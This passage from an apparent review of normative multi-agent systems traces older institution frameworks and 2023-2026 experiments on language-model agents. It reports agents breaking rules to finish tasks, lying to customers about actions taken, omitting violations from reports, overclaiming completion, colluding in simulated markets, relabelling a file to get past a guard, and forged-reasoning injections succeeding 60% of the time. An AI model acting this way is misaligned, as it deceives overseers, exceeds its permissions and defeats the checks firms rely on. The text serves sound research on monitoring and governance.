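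Researchers responded with better tools. MASFIT gave buyers a ready-made agent that needed only a shopping list and a bidding strategy. Buyers could then train the agent on past auctions, or in a live auction where its bids did not count. Fornara and colleagues describe a tool for electronic institutions in general, which generates an agent's basic code from an ISLANDER specification. An extension generates a web page that lets a person take part in place of an agent.

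Dignum and colleagues planned similar software to turn an OperA model into a working multi-agent system. OperettA later gave designers a graphical editor and some automatic checks. Such tools reduce the programming, but someone still has to find out how the organization works and decide what its norms should be. In the invoice case, the firm would still have to decide whether a late payment was worse than a risk of fraud.

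### Agents that could not reason about norms

The more flexible frameworks also needed more capable agents than developers usually had. OperA lets an agent negotiate the terms of its role, but Dignum and colleagues explain that in a simple version the agent only accepts or refuses the role as written. To negotiate, an agent would have to reason about goals and norms, an ability that Fornara and colleagues still list among the field's open challenges.

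One proposal is to give agents default rules, an idea from contract law. These background norms apply unless the parties agree otherwise, so agents need to negotiate only the exceptions. ANTE, one of the frameworks that Fornara and colleagues compare, organizes such rules in a hierarchy, and each new contract inherits the rules above it. An agent must still recognize when a default rule doesn't suit its owner.

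Default rules also leave open how severe the sanctions should be. ANTE can adjust sanctions to discourage violations, but higher ones make contracts riskier and may discourage agents from signing. A firm would therefore have to weigh compliance by its existing partners against the risk of deterring new ones.

MASFIT largely avoided these difficulties. A buyer's agent had to choose a lot and a price, while the institution handled the bidding procedure. The agent did not need to interpret a norm or decide whether to obey it. This probably helps explain why MASFIT got further than the knowledge market, where an agent would have had to judge what a colleague's future help was worth.

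### Too rigid for some work, too elaborate for the rest

The strict rules that worked for auctions did not suit every organization. Noriega argued in 2007 that they were appropriate for electronic commerce, where participants need stable procedures and clear liability. But public procurement often leaves officials some discretion, doctors must be able to depart from a medical protocol in unusual cases, and companies in a joint venture may need to change their contract while it is running.

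Later versions of the electronic-institution software were more flexible. Fornara and colleagues describe a rule engine that checks each message against a separate list of norms before the scene processes it. The engine can reject a message or respond to a violation with a corrective action. The invoice case could then use a mixed design, but the designer would have to write and maintain the norms as well as the scenes.

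Firms also had simpler alternatives, and Fornara and colleagues contrast agent institutions with two of them. Workflow (process automation) software fixes the order of steps in advance. Groupware lets people organize their own work but does not monitor whether they complete it. An agent institution could in principle combine some freedom with automatic monitoring.

This argument is stronger for OperA than for electronic institutions, because OperA's landmarks let agents choose their own route. Noriega himself compares one way of specifying an institution to a workflow. A firm that wanted a fixed procedure for its employees would have had little reason to choose an unfamiliar research tool over workflow software.

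Access-control software, which sets what each user may do, would also have covered much of the invoice case. It could give the clerk and the reviewer different permissions, and the payment program could refuse to release payment during the 10 days. If an invoice was going to be late, the two employees could discuss it with their manager. A normative framework would add an explicit record of each party's obligations to the others, but this would be most valuable if the clerk and the reviewer were programs from different suppliers, which few accounts departments had at the time.

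No published study seems to compare any of these systems with ordinary business software, so it is unknown whether a framework would have saved a firm money or prevented more mistakes. Low adoption does not settle the question either, because MASFIT's launch depended on a supplier's business plans, and better software might not have changed KennisNet users' reasons for not sharing knowledge.

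## Language-model agents with roles written in prompts, 2023 to 2026

The older frameworks needed agents that could interpret norms, which developers seldom had. A large language model can read an instruction in plain English and act on it, so in 2023 developers began to build organizations of agents without a formal specification. They wrote each role as a prompt, the text a model receives before it starts work. They wrote the procedure as additional text or as a short program that passed messages from one agent to the next.

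### Software companies made of prompts

Two systems from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev, made this approach popular. Both imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, a product manager turns the user's request into requirements, an architect produces a design, an engineer writes the code and a tester checks it. Each role hands its work to the next under a standard operating procedure. ChatDev divides the job into phases such as design, coding and testing. In each phase, two agents, such as a programmer and a reviewer, discuss the task until they agree on a result.

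Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language-model agent systems with classic multi-agent systems. They call the role text a profile, which a person writes in advance to keep the agent to its part of the work. The agents coordinate in natural language, which is flexible but ambiguous. Earlier researchers had designed formal languages partly to prevent misunderstandings. Bădică and colleagues also warn that developers who ignore the older research may work on problems it has already solved.

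Role-playing teams have since become much less popular. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Xu and colleagues' finding that a single agent with the same tools and information often matches or beats a team, at much lower cost. The usual design now is one capable agent inside a harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) describes a harness as the code that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and whether anything checks its actions.

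Such an agent still receives rules from many places. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, mention system prompts, skill files, tool descriptions and the tiered AGENTS.md instruction files that popular coding agents read. Some systems, such as Agent Swarm from the developers of the Kimi models, also run many agents at once. A role in these systems is more often a set of instructions and tools for one job than a character like "chief executive".

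### What a prompt leaves out

| Part | Older frameworks | Roles in prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A named position, with rules about who may hold it | A passage of text |
| Obligation | A norm, often with a condition and a deadline | An instruction |
| Role incompatibility | A rule that software checks when an agent takes a role | The developer's choice to run two agents, often on the same model |
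| Pending duties | A governor's list or a normative board | Usually just the conversation so far |
| Violation | An event that software blocks or records | Usually nothing, unless another agent notices |
| Norm conflict | A weight, a ranking or curtailment | The model's judgement at the time |

In the invoice case, a developer would write in the clerk's prompt that it must pay every approved invoice by the due date, and in the reviewer's prompt that it must not release money to a supplier whose bank details changed fewer than 10 days ago. Writing these prompts takes minutes and doesn't require defining missions, landmarks or domain axioms.

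When the reviewer refuses the release on day 25, it can explain why. The clerk can then work out that it will miss the due date, tell a manager and suggest calling the supplier, even if no designer foresaw the problem. In the older frameworks, a designer had to write that response in advance.

But the prompts don't ensure that any of this happens. If the clerk's session ends on day 25, the firm may have no record that it still owes the money, and no program will restart the clerk on day 35. AMELI's list of pending obligations had no dates, but it did record the debt. If the reviewer miscounts the days and releases the money early, no software records a violation.

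The text of a role is also easier to imitate than a formal position. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) summarizes an experiment on how models recognize the source of a message, such as the user or a tool. Text that sounded like it came from one of these sources registered inside the model as if it did. Attackers who planted forged reasoning in user messages and tool results succeeded 60% of the time against leading models. A fraudster's email that reads like an internal instruction might fool the clerk in a similar way, whereas AMELI identifies a sender by its governor, regardless of wording.

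### What goes wrong in teams

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Six expert annotators helped develop a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

Agents disobeyed their role specification in only 1.5% of the failures. They disobeyed the task specification in 11.8%, and misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3%. The first figure does not show that agents reliably obey role norms, because the tasks were mostly exercises such as programming and mathematics, and a prompt to act as a programmer forbids very little.

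The 1.5% figure also understates how much role descriptions mattered. When Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role prompts, its success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points. Changing how the agents' work was connected raised it by 15.6 points. This fits the argument behind MOISE+ that an organization needs a plan as well as roles. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove the failures.

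Later work partly supports this. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same list to agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Repeating a step was the most common failure for all three, though GPT-OSS-120B did it 86 times and Gemini 3 Flash 36 times. Faulty checking was a better sign that a run had failed, occurring in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones.

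*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the errors that develop while agents deliberate over several rounds. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same errors do no harm.

### Following a company's policies

A firm learns more from tests in which agents handle customers' money than from coding exercises. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, built a simulated bank with a 40-section manual whose rules paraphrase European law. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes. A program scored the agents' actions rather than their reports. The agents handled 87.3% to 92.1% of the cases correctly, depending on the harness.

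Most errors involved a few rules. Agents almost never broke rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing a balance. They did much worse on rules that required counting days. For example, they correctly handled only 67% to 71% of cases involving a customer's right to withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. The fraud rule in the invoice case is also of this kind.

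One harness added a reviewer, a second copy of the same model that could block an action. The reviewer cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of episodes without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests. But in the credit withdrawal cases, 66.7% were correct with or without the reviewer. Huyut thinks the reviewer probably made the same date error as the agent. If so, a firm that uses two copies of one model as clerk and reviewer gets less protection than it would from two employees, who are less likely to make the same mistake.

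These models were of moderate size and had reasoning switched off, and stronger ones would probably count better. A payment program can compare two dates without a language model.

The agents did not reliably report what they had done. In 26% of the violations, the agent told the customer it had not done what it had just done, so a manager who read only the conversation would have seen a correct refusal. The boards in MOISE had a similar weakness, because they relied on agents to report that they had achieved their goals.

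*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a stricter test, produced much lower scores. It gave seven models 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance and other regulated fields. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the required process in only 13.8%. For example, an agent might file a customer's dispute correctly without telling the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation. In OperA's terms, that agent reached the final landmark but skipped an earlier one.

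Even the best model, GLM-5.1, satisfied both tests in only 21.7% of its runs. One reason for the low success rates is that a run failed if the agent missed a single requirement, however minor. Most of the failures also depended on the verdict of another language model, but it agreed with an expert on 88% of the runs they both judged, so their disagreement is too small to explain the gap.

### When the rule blocks the job

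In most of these cases, an agent could both do its job and follow the rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 scenarios, set in seven invented organizations, in which an agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule. In one scenario, a finance procedure requires two signatures before a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The approvers are away and the agent cannot contact them, so it must either break the rule or stop and report.

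Lee and colleagues varied where the agent met the rule. In one version, the user stated it in the instruction, and in another it appeared in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also ran each task with and without persistence. A persistent agent had instructions to see the job through, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Averaged over 12 open models, the agents broke the rule at these rates:

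| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents generally broke the rule after noticing it. In 98.3% of the violations with persistence and the rule in a document, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 such violations sampled, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. The most common reason for going ahead was the user's goal.

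When the normal route was blocked, many agents took an emergency route that the document reserved for other situations. Exceptions such as the one suggested for the invoice case under MOISE+, where a visit to the supplier replaces the 10-day wait, carry a similar risk, because an agent under pressure to finish may use them without meeting their conditions.

An organization specification that an agent only reads is an internal document in this sense. A firm could repeat the important norms in each task instruction, but someone would have to know which norms mattered for that task.

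Models varied widely around these averages. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of the tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Every scenario forced a choice between the rule and the task, so the rates do not estimate everyday misconduct.

### When two people give conflicting instructions

In the invoice case, the finance manager might order the clerk to pay while the risk manager orders it to wait. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on conflicts like this. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks the agent to continue. Given each person's authority and the company's overall goal, the agent has to decide which requests to accept and then carry those out.

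The best models were good at choosing which requests to accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both accepting the wrong requests and refusing the right ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9. Models carried out the accepted requests less accurately when other requests conflicted with them. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

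Compliance could also weaken over a long conversation. In a separate test, agents had to keep confidential information from people without permission to see it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. A reviewer that at first refuses to release a payment might therefore give way if the clerk keeps asking, though the test did not involve payment requests.

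Authority in a firm depends on the subject as well as on seniority. The finance manager may outrank the fraud reviewer but still have no right to waive the fraud rule. Yang and colleagues gave each person a single level of authority, so their test provides little evidence about such cases. They recommend that firms derive authority from an explicit policy that others can audit, which is close to what an organization specification provides.

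A firm could instead number its instructions by priority, much as MOISE-Inst gives each norm a weight. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 12 priority levels. Models were supposed to follow the instruction with the lower number or, in a tie, the later one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 13 models, got 42.7% of the 853 tasks right.

The scoring was strict. In the coding tasks, for instance, the program had to work and satisfy all the prevailing instructions, six on average. But the models also reacted to details that should not matter, whereas a program that compares the weights 1 and 2 gives the same answer every time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points on the coding tasks when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ranks with scores in which the higher number prevailed. Shifting the scores slightly, without changing their order, changed the result on at least 8% of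 the tasks for five of six models.

GPT-5.4 solved 60.9% of the coding tasks with a high level of reasoning, compared with 15.5% with none. The invoice conflict needs only two priority levels, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 got more than 99% right in some two-level tests. Numbered priorities may therefore work well for a handful of rules but badly for a long policy manual.

### Is understanding the rule enough?

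*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for the view that formal roles are unnecessary because strong models understand written rules. In its experiment, a planning agent could do better by sending a restricted file to a specialist at another organization, but the rules prohibited this without approval. With no rule in its prompt, the agent broke the restriction in 46 of 384 episodes. A short rule reduced the violations to 27 and a detailed one to zero.

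The detailed rule's author had foreseen the relevant loophole and specified that ordinary changes to a file, such as relabelling it, do not lift the restriction. Adding the file's original permission to this rule should have made it even clearer, but agents given that version broke the restriction 7 times. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.8%. The agents chose from a short list of actions, not from everything a work computer allows.

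Unfinished-Bench supports the optimistic view in one respect, because half the models broke rules stated in documents in at most 6.2% of the tasks without persistence. A firm can therefore choose a model that usually stops when it should.

In the same experiment, Gemma 4 31B broke rules in 66.0% of the tasks when the rules appeared in documents, but in only 1.5% when the user stated the same rules. It could evidently understand and follow them, but it gave them less weight against the task when they came from documents. A more capable model will be better at counting days and ranking many instructions, but it will resist the pressure to finish a task only if it has also learned in training to leave a job unfinished.

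Suppose a firm has 20 invoices a month on which the due date and the fraud rule conflict. If its reviewer broke the rule as often as GLM 5.3 did with persistence, the firm would wrongly release money about once every five months. At the 14.4% rate of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another of the more compliant models, it would do so about three times a month. Some firms might accept the first rate. A firm would need to check the payments to know its own rate, because Lee and colleagues found that agents often left the violation out of their final reports.

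## Experiments with explicit institutions for language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

A language-model agent that is given a rule only as text may break it to finish its task. In 2026, several researchers tested software outside the model that records, blocks or penalizes what agents do, a remedy that resembles the older frameworks. In the most detailed test of sanctions, warnings and fines cut severe collusion between simulated firms from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban made little difference.

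### A market that two firms can divide

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this test in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms, each run by a language-model agent, make products A and B. One firm makes A more cheaply than the other does, and the other makes B more cheaply. In each round, each agent reads up to 30 rounds of market history and its own notes, then decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. Each agent is prompted to maximize long-run profit and cannot send messages to the other.

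The price of product *j* is

*P*ⱼ = *α*ⱼ − *Q*ⱼ/*β*ⱼ

where *Q*ⱼ is the total output of *j*, *α*ⱼ is the price when output is close to zero, and *β*ⱼ sets how quickly the price falls as output grows.

The experiment builds on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model firms divided such a market between them without being told to. There, *α* was 100, *β* was 2, and a unit cost 40 or 50 dollars to make. A firm that competes as well as it can makes about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 dollars a round. If each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, it earns 1,800 dollars, and customers pay 70 dollars a unit instead of about 63.

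Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4 based on how far the firms' specialization and each firm's dominance of one product exceeded the competitive level. In the example above, complete division scores 4, or "severe". A run would also score 4 if one firm put more than about 84% of its output into one product.

### Warnings, fines and a way back

They compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, each prompt included a fixed text that banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. The text also mentioned that someone might monitor the firms, but a firm that ignored it faced no consequences.

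The third condition used a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended. It can return to active when a sanction expires or it changes its behaviour. Each norm specifies who must do what, under which condition, and which move follows a violation. Norms in MOISE-Inst had a similar form and also included the sanction.

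Two ordinary programs apply the graph. The Oracle checks public market data for four signs of collusion:

- The firms change their output in the same direction at the same time.
- Their outputs stay very similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominates a product.
- A firm concentrates on one product.

If the Oracle finds enough evidence, the Controller moves the firm to its next standing, provided the graph contains that move, and records the case in a log that allows only additions. The supervisors and manager in MOISE-Inst divided the work in much the same way.

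Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. A suspended firm produces nothing for a set number of rounds. A firm that improves its behaviour for two rounds earns a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level.

Fines deter a profit-maximizing firm if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

where *p* is the chance of a sanction, *S* is its expected cost and Δ*π* is the extra profit from collusion. In the example, collusion adds about 356 dollars a round. A fine of 35% on a profit of 1,800 dollars costs 630 dollars, so it deters the firm only if the chance of a fine is at least about 56%. At the 75% rate, a chance of about 26% is enough.

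Apart from suspension, the system never blocks a firm's decision. Instead, every prompt includes a notice with both firms' standing, the firm's own penalties and advice on how to recover.

### What happened in 270 runs

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings used the same model for both firms, and three used different models. Each condition had 90 completed runs, 15 per pairing.

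| Result | No rule | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit (dollars) | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the mean score by 1.28 points compared with no rule, a large effect. The reported spread between runs implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 points, but this treats the runs as independent, although many share the same models. A stricter test treats each of the six pairings as a single observation. The score fell in all six, which gives a *p*-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can produce with six pairings.

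The written ban lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

The threat of sanctions rarely made firms comply from the start. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Firms typically began to divide the market and then partly retreated.

The benefit to customers is less clear. The notices advised firms to diversify, and the collusion score mainly measures whether they do. A firm could follow that advice and still keep prices high by making less of both products. Profits fell by 16%, but fines may account for part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might also learn to stay just within the Oracle's fixed thresholds.

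### Blocking an action before it takes effect

The experiment in which an agent could send a restricted file to an outside specialist was part of the POLIS research programme, which also tested regimentation. Abdullah X added a guard, a program that checks each action before it takes effect, much as AMELI checks each message. One version checked the file's current permission, while the other checked its original permission and any approved changes since.

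The first guard let through violations in 22 of 384 episodes, all in scenarios where an ordinary change to the file could also change its current permission. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations. In one run, it noted that the policy blocked the outside specialist, relabelled the file, and then sent it. In a follow-up on harder cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bypassed the same guard in 25.0% of episodes. A payment system would have the same weakness if it relied on a "bank details verified" box that the clerk's agent could tick.

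Agents committed no violations under either the second guard or the detailed written rule. With the written rule, they never attempted a prohibited action. Under the second guard, they attempted prohibited actions in 51 episodes, compared with 46 when there was no rule, so telling them about the guard did not deter them. The guard blocked every attempt, and the agents still finished the task properly in 44 of the 51 episodes, so the firm usually lost little useful work.

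The study did not test the detailed rule together with the second guard, the combination a cautious firm would probably choose. It also tested less interaction between agents than its subject suggests, because only the planning agent made decisions in these episodes.

### Replacing the agents and keeping the institution

The older frameworks assumed that an institution's guarantees would hold regardless of which agents took part. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this assumption in Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants have standing duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. Software checks every attempted action against the state of the simulated world, then either records it in a permanent ledger or refuses it with a specific reason.

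They wanted to know whether five properties would survive changes to the agents:

- The settlement has a single official history.
- Every invalid act meets a refusal with a reason.
- An agent that restarts can recover its duties from the ledger.
- The ledger never accepts the same work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

Simple deterministic programs normally control the inhabitants. In 12 runs, Marsden and colleagues replaced these programs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and all five properties held. In three of them, they shut the model down mid-task and restarted it with no memory. It recovered its duties from the ledger and never had the same work accepted twice. A clerk's agent with such a ledger could still look up on day 35 that it owed the supplier money, even if its session had ended on day 25.

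Some of this was bound to happen, since software that refuses invalid acts will refuse them from any sender. Marsden and colleagues reply that databases are also built to keep their records consistent, and it still matters whether they do so under load. By that standard, the last property remains untested, because all 2,581 of the model's claims that a duty was complete were true and the software never had a false one to reject. False claims are common elsewhere. In *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), agents on seven models claimed completion 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than they achieved it.

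Other behaviour depended on the agents. When another inhabitant had reserved a resource, the original programs tried to use it about 40 times per run, while the language model stopped after one to three refusals. In a separate experiment, the original programs received a report of a load of ore that did not exist. Those that trusted the source acted on the report about 900 times per run, and those that distrusted it never did. The software refused all 5,455 attempts. Regimentation therefore kept the ledger correct but did not prevent wasted attempts, and a firm using language-model agents would pay for every attempt.

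The quality of the institution's records also mattered. A tribunal in Copperhollow investigates mine collapses, some of which saboteurs cause. When warning signs also recorded the previous reading, the tribunal could tell a sudden change from a long-standing fault, and its false accusations fell from 44 to 4 in 107 cases of sabotage. It reached just as many verdicts without that record, so counting verdicts alone would not have revealed the problem.

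Marsden and colleagues gave no agent a reason to look for a way around the institution, though the POLIS results suggest that some models will find one if it exists. The substitution also involved only one language model, with three runs in each situation.

### Who bears the loss

The effect of sanctions may depend more on the model than the effect of blocking does. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) reports 33,924 games in which only the rule for allocating a loss changed. Three agents share 12 units of resources unequally, and each decides how much to contribute to a common fund. If the fund reaches its target within three rounds, all the survivors are safe. Depending on the rule, a failed round eliminates the poorest agent, the richest, one chosen at random, one chosen by vote, or nobody until the end. Elimination stands for penalties such as shutting an agent down.

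Suppose three agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents could reach it together. But if the rule eliminates the poorest agent, they can contribute nothing in the first round, lose that agent and still reach the target later.

Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule with Gemini 3 Pro (9% eliminated) but the most dangerous with Claude Haiku 4.5 (58%). A firm that changed its agents' model would therefore need to test its sanctions again. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) similarly reports that rules about the order of moves, communication and matching can change what groups of language-model agents achieve, even when their instructions about payoffs stay the same.

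Chen also tested whether naming the victim mattered. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was the victim in 81% of cases when the prompt named the poorest as the victim, and in 22% when it did not. Because the payoffs were identical in both conditions, Chen concludes that the naming drives the behaviour. But the sentence naming the victim was also the agents' only information about who would lose. A richer agent that reads it knows it is safe, so agents that work out the consequences of a rule and act on them would also be expected to produce this result.

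Two further results support this interpretation. Over three rounds, agents whose prompt did not name the victim often inferred the rule from the first elimination, and the figure rose to 65%. When the prompt did name the victim, removing its dramatic wording lowered the figure only from 87% to 84%. The agents evidently reacted to the rule's content and hardly at all to its tone.

### Can a fine deter a language model?

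Unlike a person, a language-model agent loses no money of its own when it is fined. Unless someone uses the fine to train the model, the fine can influence the agent only through text that the agent reads later, such as a lower profit in the market history, a notice of the penalty or an entry in its own notes.

This makes it hard to say why the governance graph worked. Suspending firms, which stopped them from acting, cannot explain most of the effect, because the Controller did so only 12 times in 90 runs. Telling agents that something is forbidden is not enough either, since the written ban had little effect. Agents may have weighed the fines against the profit they were prompted to seek. The notices may also have helped apart from the fines, by giving each firm fresh feedback and practical advice, including how many more clean rounds it needed, while the written ban was the same in every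 round.

An experiment could separate these explanations by sending the same notices without deducting money, and by deducting money without sending notices. The published comparison includes neither condition. If the notices worked just as well without deductions, the amount of the fine would matter only as a number in the prompt.

The text agents see can change their behaviour without changing their payoffs, though the measured effect is small. In another POLIS experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and software limited each request to 30. When agents could see the limit, some that needed less than 30 requested exactly 30. When their goal was the group's welfare, this happened in 16 of 256 decisions, compared with 2 of 256 when the limit was hidden. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number to zero.

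On balance, the evidence favours a limited form of deterrence, in which an agent tends to avoid a loss if it can read about the loss and if the loss counts against the goal in its prompt. The agents in the market had instructions to maximize profit, and those in Chen's games had instructions to survive and become the richest. When the goal was cooperative instead, the poorest agent's elimination rate fell from 87% to 68%. A clerk's agent whose prompt mentions only paying invoices has no comparable reason to avoid a fine. The firm could make a high compliance score part of the agent's goal, but the agent might then decide that an early release is worth the penalty.

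Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues present the theory behind the governance graph in a companion paper. They argue that models can acquire goals their developers did not intend, so safety should come from an environment in which complying is in an agent's interest. But a fine that reduces profit deters only agents that value profit, and models with unintended goals may not. They partly answer this objection by including limits on what agents can do, which work regardless of an agent's goals. They also propose using the record of sanctions to train models, so that a sanction could change the model itself, but nobody has yet tested this.

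The evidence supports blocking much more strongly than fines for a payment that the firm cannot reverse. Almost a quarter of runs still ended in strong or severe collusion under the governance graph, while the better POLIS guard stopped every prohibited attempt.

### MOISE and JaCaMo with language models

None of these experiments used MOISE or JaCaMo. Published work connecting those systems to language models consists of designs or demonstrations, and most of it concerns the agents rather than the organization around them. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues use a language model to generate plans for agents written in AgentSpeak(L), which JaCaMo's agent language builds on. A prototype built with JaCaMo uses a language model to translate between people's sentences and the agents' formal messages.

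*An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses MOISE+ to organize agents, but these agents learn by trial and error and are not language models. Designers assign them MOISE+ roles and missions, which the training software takes into account. The link between MOISE+ and the software covers obligations and permissions but not role compatibility, which a firm would need to prevent one agent from being both the clerk and the reviewer.

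The closest design for language-model agents uses a different organizational model, called Sonar. *LAMAS*, by Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues, divides each job between two agents. A position agent holds the job's rights and obligations and supervises a member agent, which does the work and can be a language model, an ordinary program or a person. A firm could therefore replace the model without rewriting the position, much as AMELI's governors let any agent take part. The system would also compare event logs with the organization's specification and revise the specification while running. The paper reports no experiment with this architecture.

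*A Hybrid Role-Based Reference Architecture for LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Systems* (Aşıcı and Gürcan, 2026) also separates a role's specification from its implementation, and demonstrates the architecture with hotel reservations. No published experiment appears to compare language-model agents with and without a MOISE organization, so it is unknown whether MOISE's missions and role rules would improve the agents' behaviour.

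### Norms that never clash

None of the experiments tested a norm conflict. The firms in the Cournot market had a goal that conflicted with a norm, but they could always obey the norm and earn less. In POLIS, the agent could always use the internal specialist or ask for approval. The inhabitants of Copperhollow competed for resources and heard contradictory reports, but their duties did not conflict. Chen's games applied one rule at a time.

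The governance graph may contain an unintended conflict. Its notices advise both firms to diversify. If both followed this advice fully by making equal amounts of A and B, their outputs could become identical, and the Oracle treats outputs that stay very similar as a sign of collusion. The firms can avoid both problems if their outputs differ somewhat, but not too much. The published results do not separate the four signs, so they do not show whether any firm was fined for following the advice.

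SpecHarness, the system described in *Who Holds the Pen?*, turns written requirements into checks that software enforces, but requirements that are ambiguous, subjective, impossible to verify or in conflict with one another remain advice to the agent. This avoids enforcing contradictory requirements, but it leaves the decision to the model in the cases where the requirements provide the least guidance.

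In the invoice case, SpecHarness could enforce both the due date and the fraud rule if it classified them before the supplier changed its bank details. The reviewer would then have to wait, and the clerk would miss the deadline. If SpecHarness instead recognized the conflict and treated both rules as advice, no software would stop the reviewer from releasing the money to a fraudster.

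## Applying the models to a firm's language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

A firm can settle a conflict between its agents' rules only if somebody knows about it, and often nobody will, because different departments set up the agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how business units automate their work independently and then find that their agents have to deal with one another. An HR agent that processes a new employee, for example, needs an IT agent to provide access and a finance agent to set up payroll. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, even when one firm controls them all.

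They identify six ways in which such a group can fail. In the invoice case, suppose the accounts department built the clerk and the risk department built the reviewer. The six failures might then look like this:

| Failure | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Errors that spread | The clerk misreads an amount, and every later agent treats it as checked |
| Miscommunication | The reviewer answers "not yet", and the clerk records a final refusal |
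| Shared weaknesses | Both agents run on the same model and miscount the same 10 days |
| Conformity | The reviewer releases the money because the clerk sounds certain |
| Wrong assumptions about other agents | The clerk assumes the reviewer has seen the supplier's email |
| Mixed motives | The clerk has instructions to pay on time, and the reviewer has instructions to prevent fraud |

Reid and colleagues do not estimate how often each failure occurs. The last row is the conflict between the due date and the fraud rule. Each department could test its own agent thoroughly and still miss this conflict. To find it in advance, the firm has to collect both departments' rules in one organization specification.

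### From policy documents to norms

Language models can now do much of the translation from policy text to norms. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) tested this on 714 sentences from requirements documents for health records, course registration and conferences. For each sentence, a model filled in a fixed template recording who may, must or must not do what, and under which condition. An ordinary program then converted the templates into a policy for Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

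Habib and colleagues judged 95.7% of the results faithful to their sentences. That figure includes results with minor problems, such as too general a name; 77.0% of all results had no problems. An older method without a language model identified the right type of rule for 33% to 74% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, and the new method did so for 72% to 97%. The older method had reached about 75% accuracy on real documents, according to *Text2NGAC* (2026), an earlier paper from Habib's group.

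To catch the remaining errors, the system writes each rule back into English and asks a model whether the original sentence states it. This check and a few simpler ones sent 75 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 that were wrong. Adding a second model from another family reduced missed errors only from five to four.

Three of the five missed errors were dropped conditions. Such an error would be serious in the invoice case, because without its condition the fraud rule would always forbid the reviewer from releasing money.

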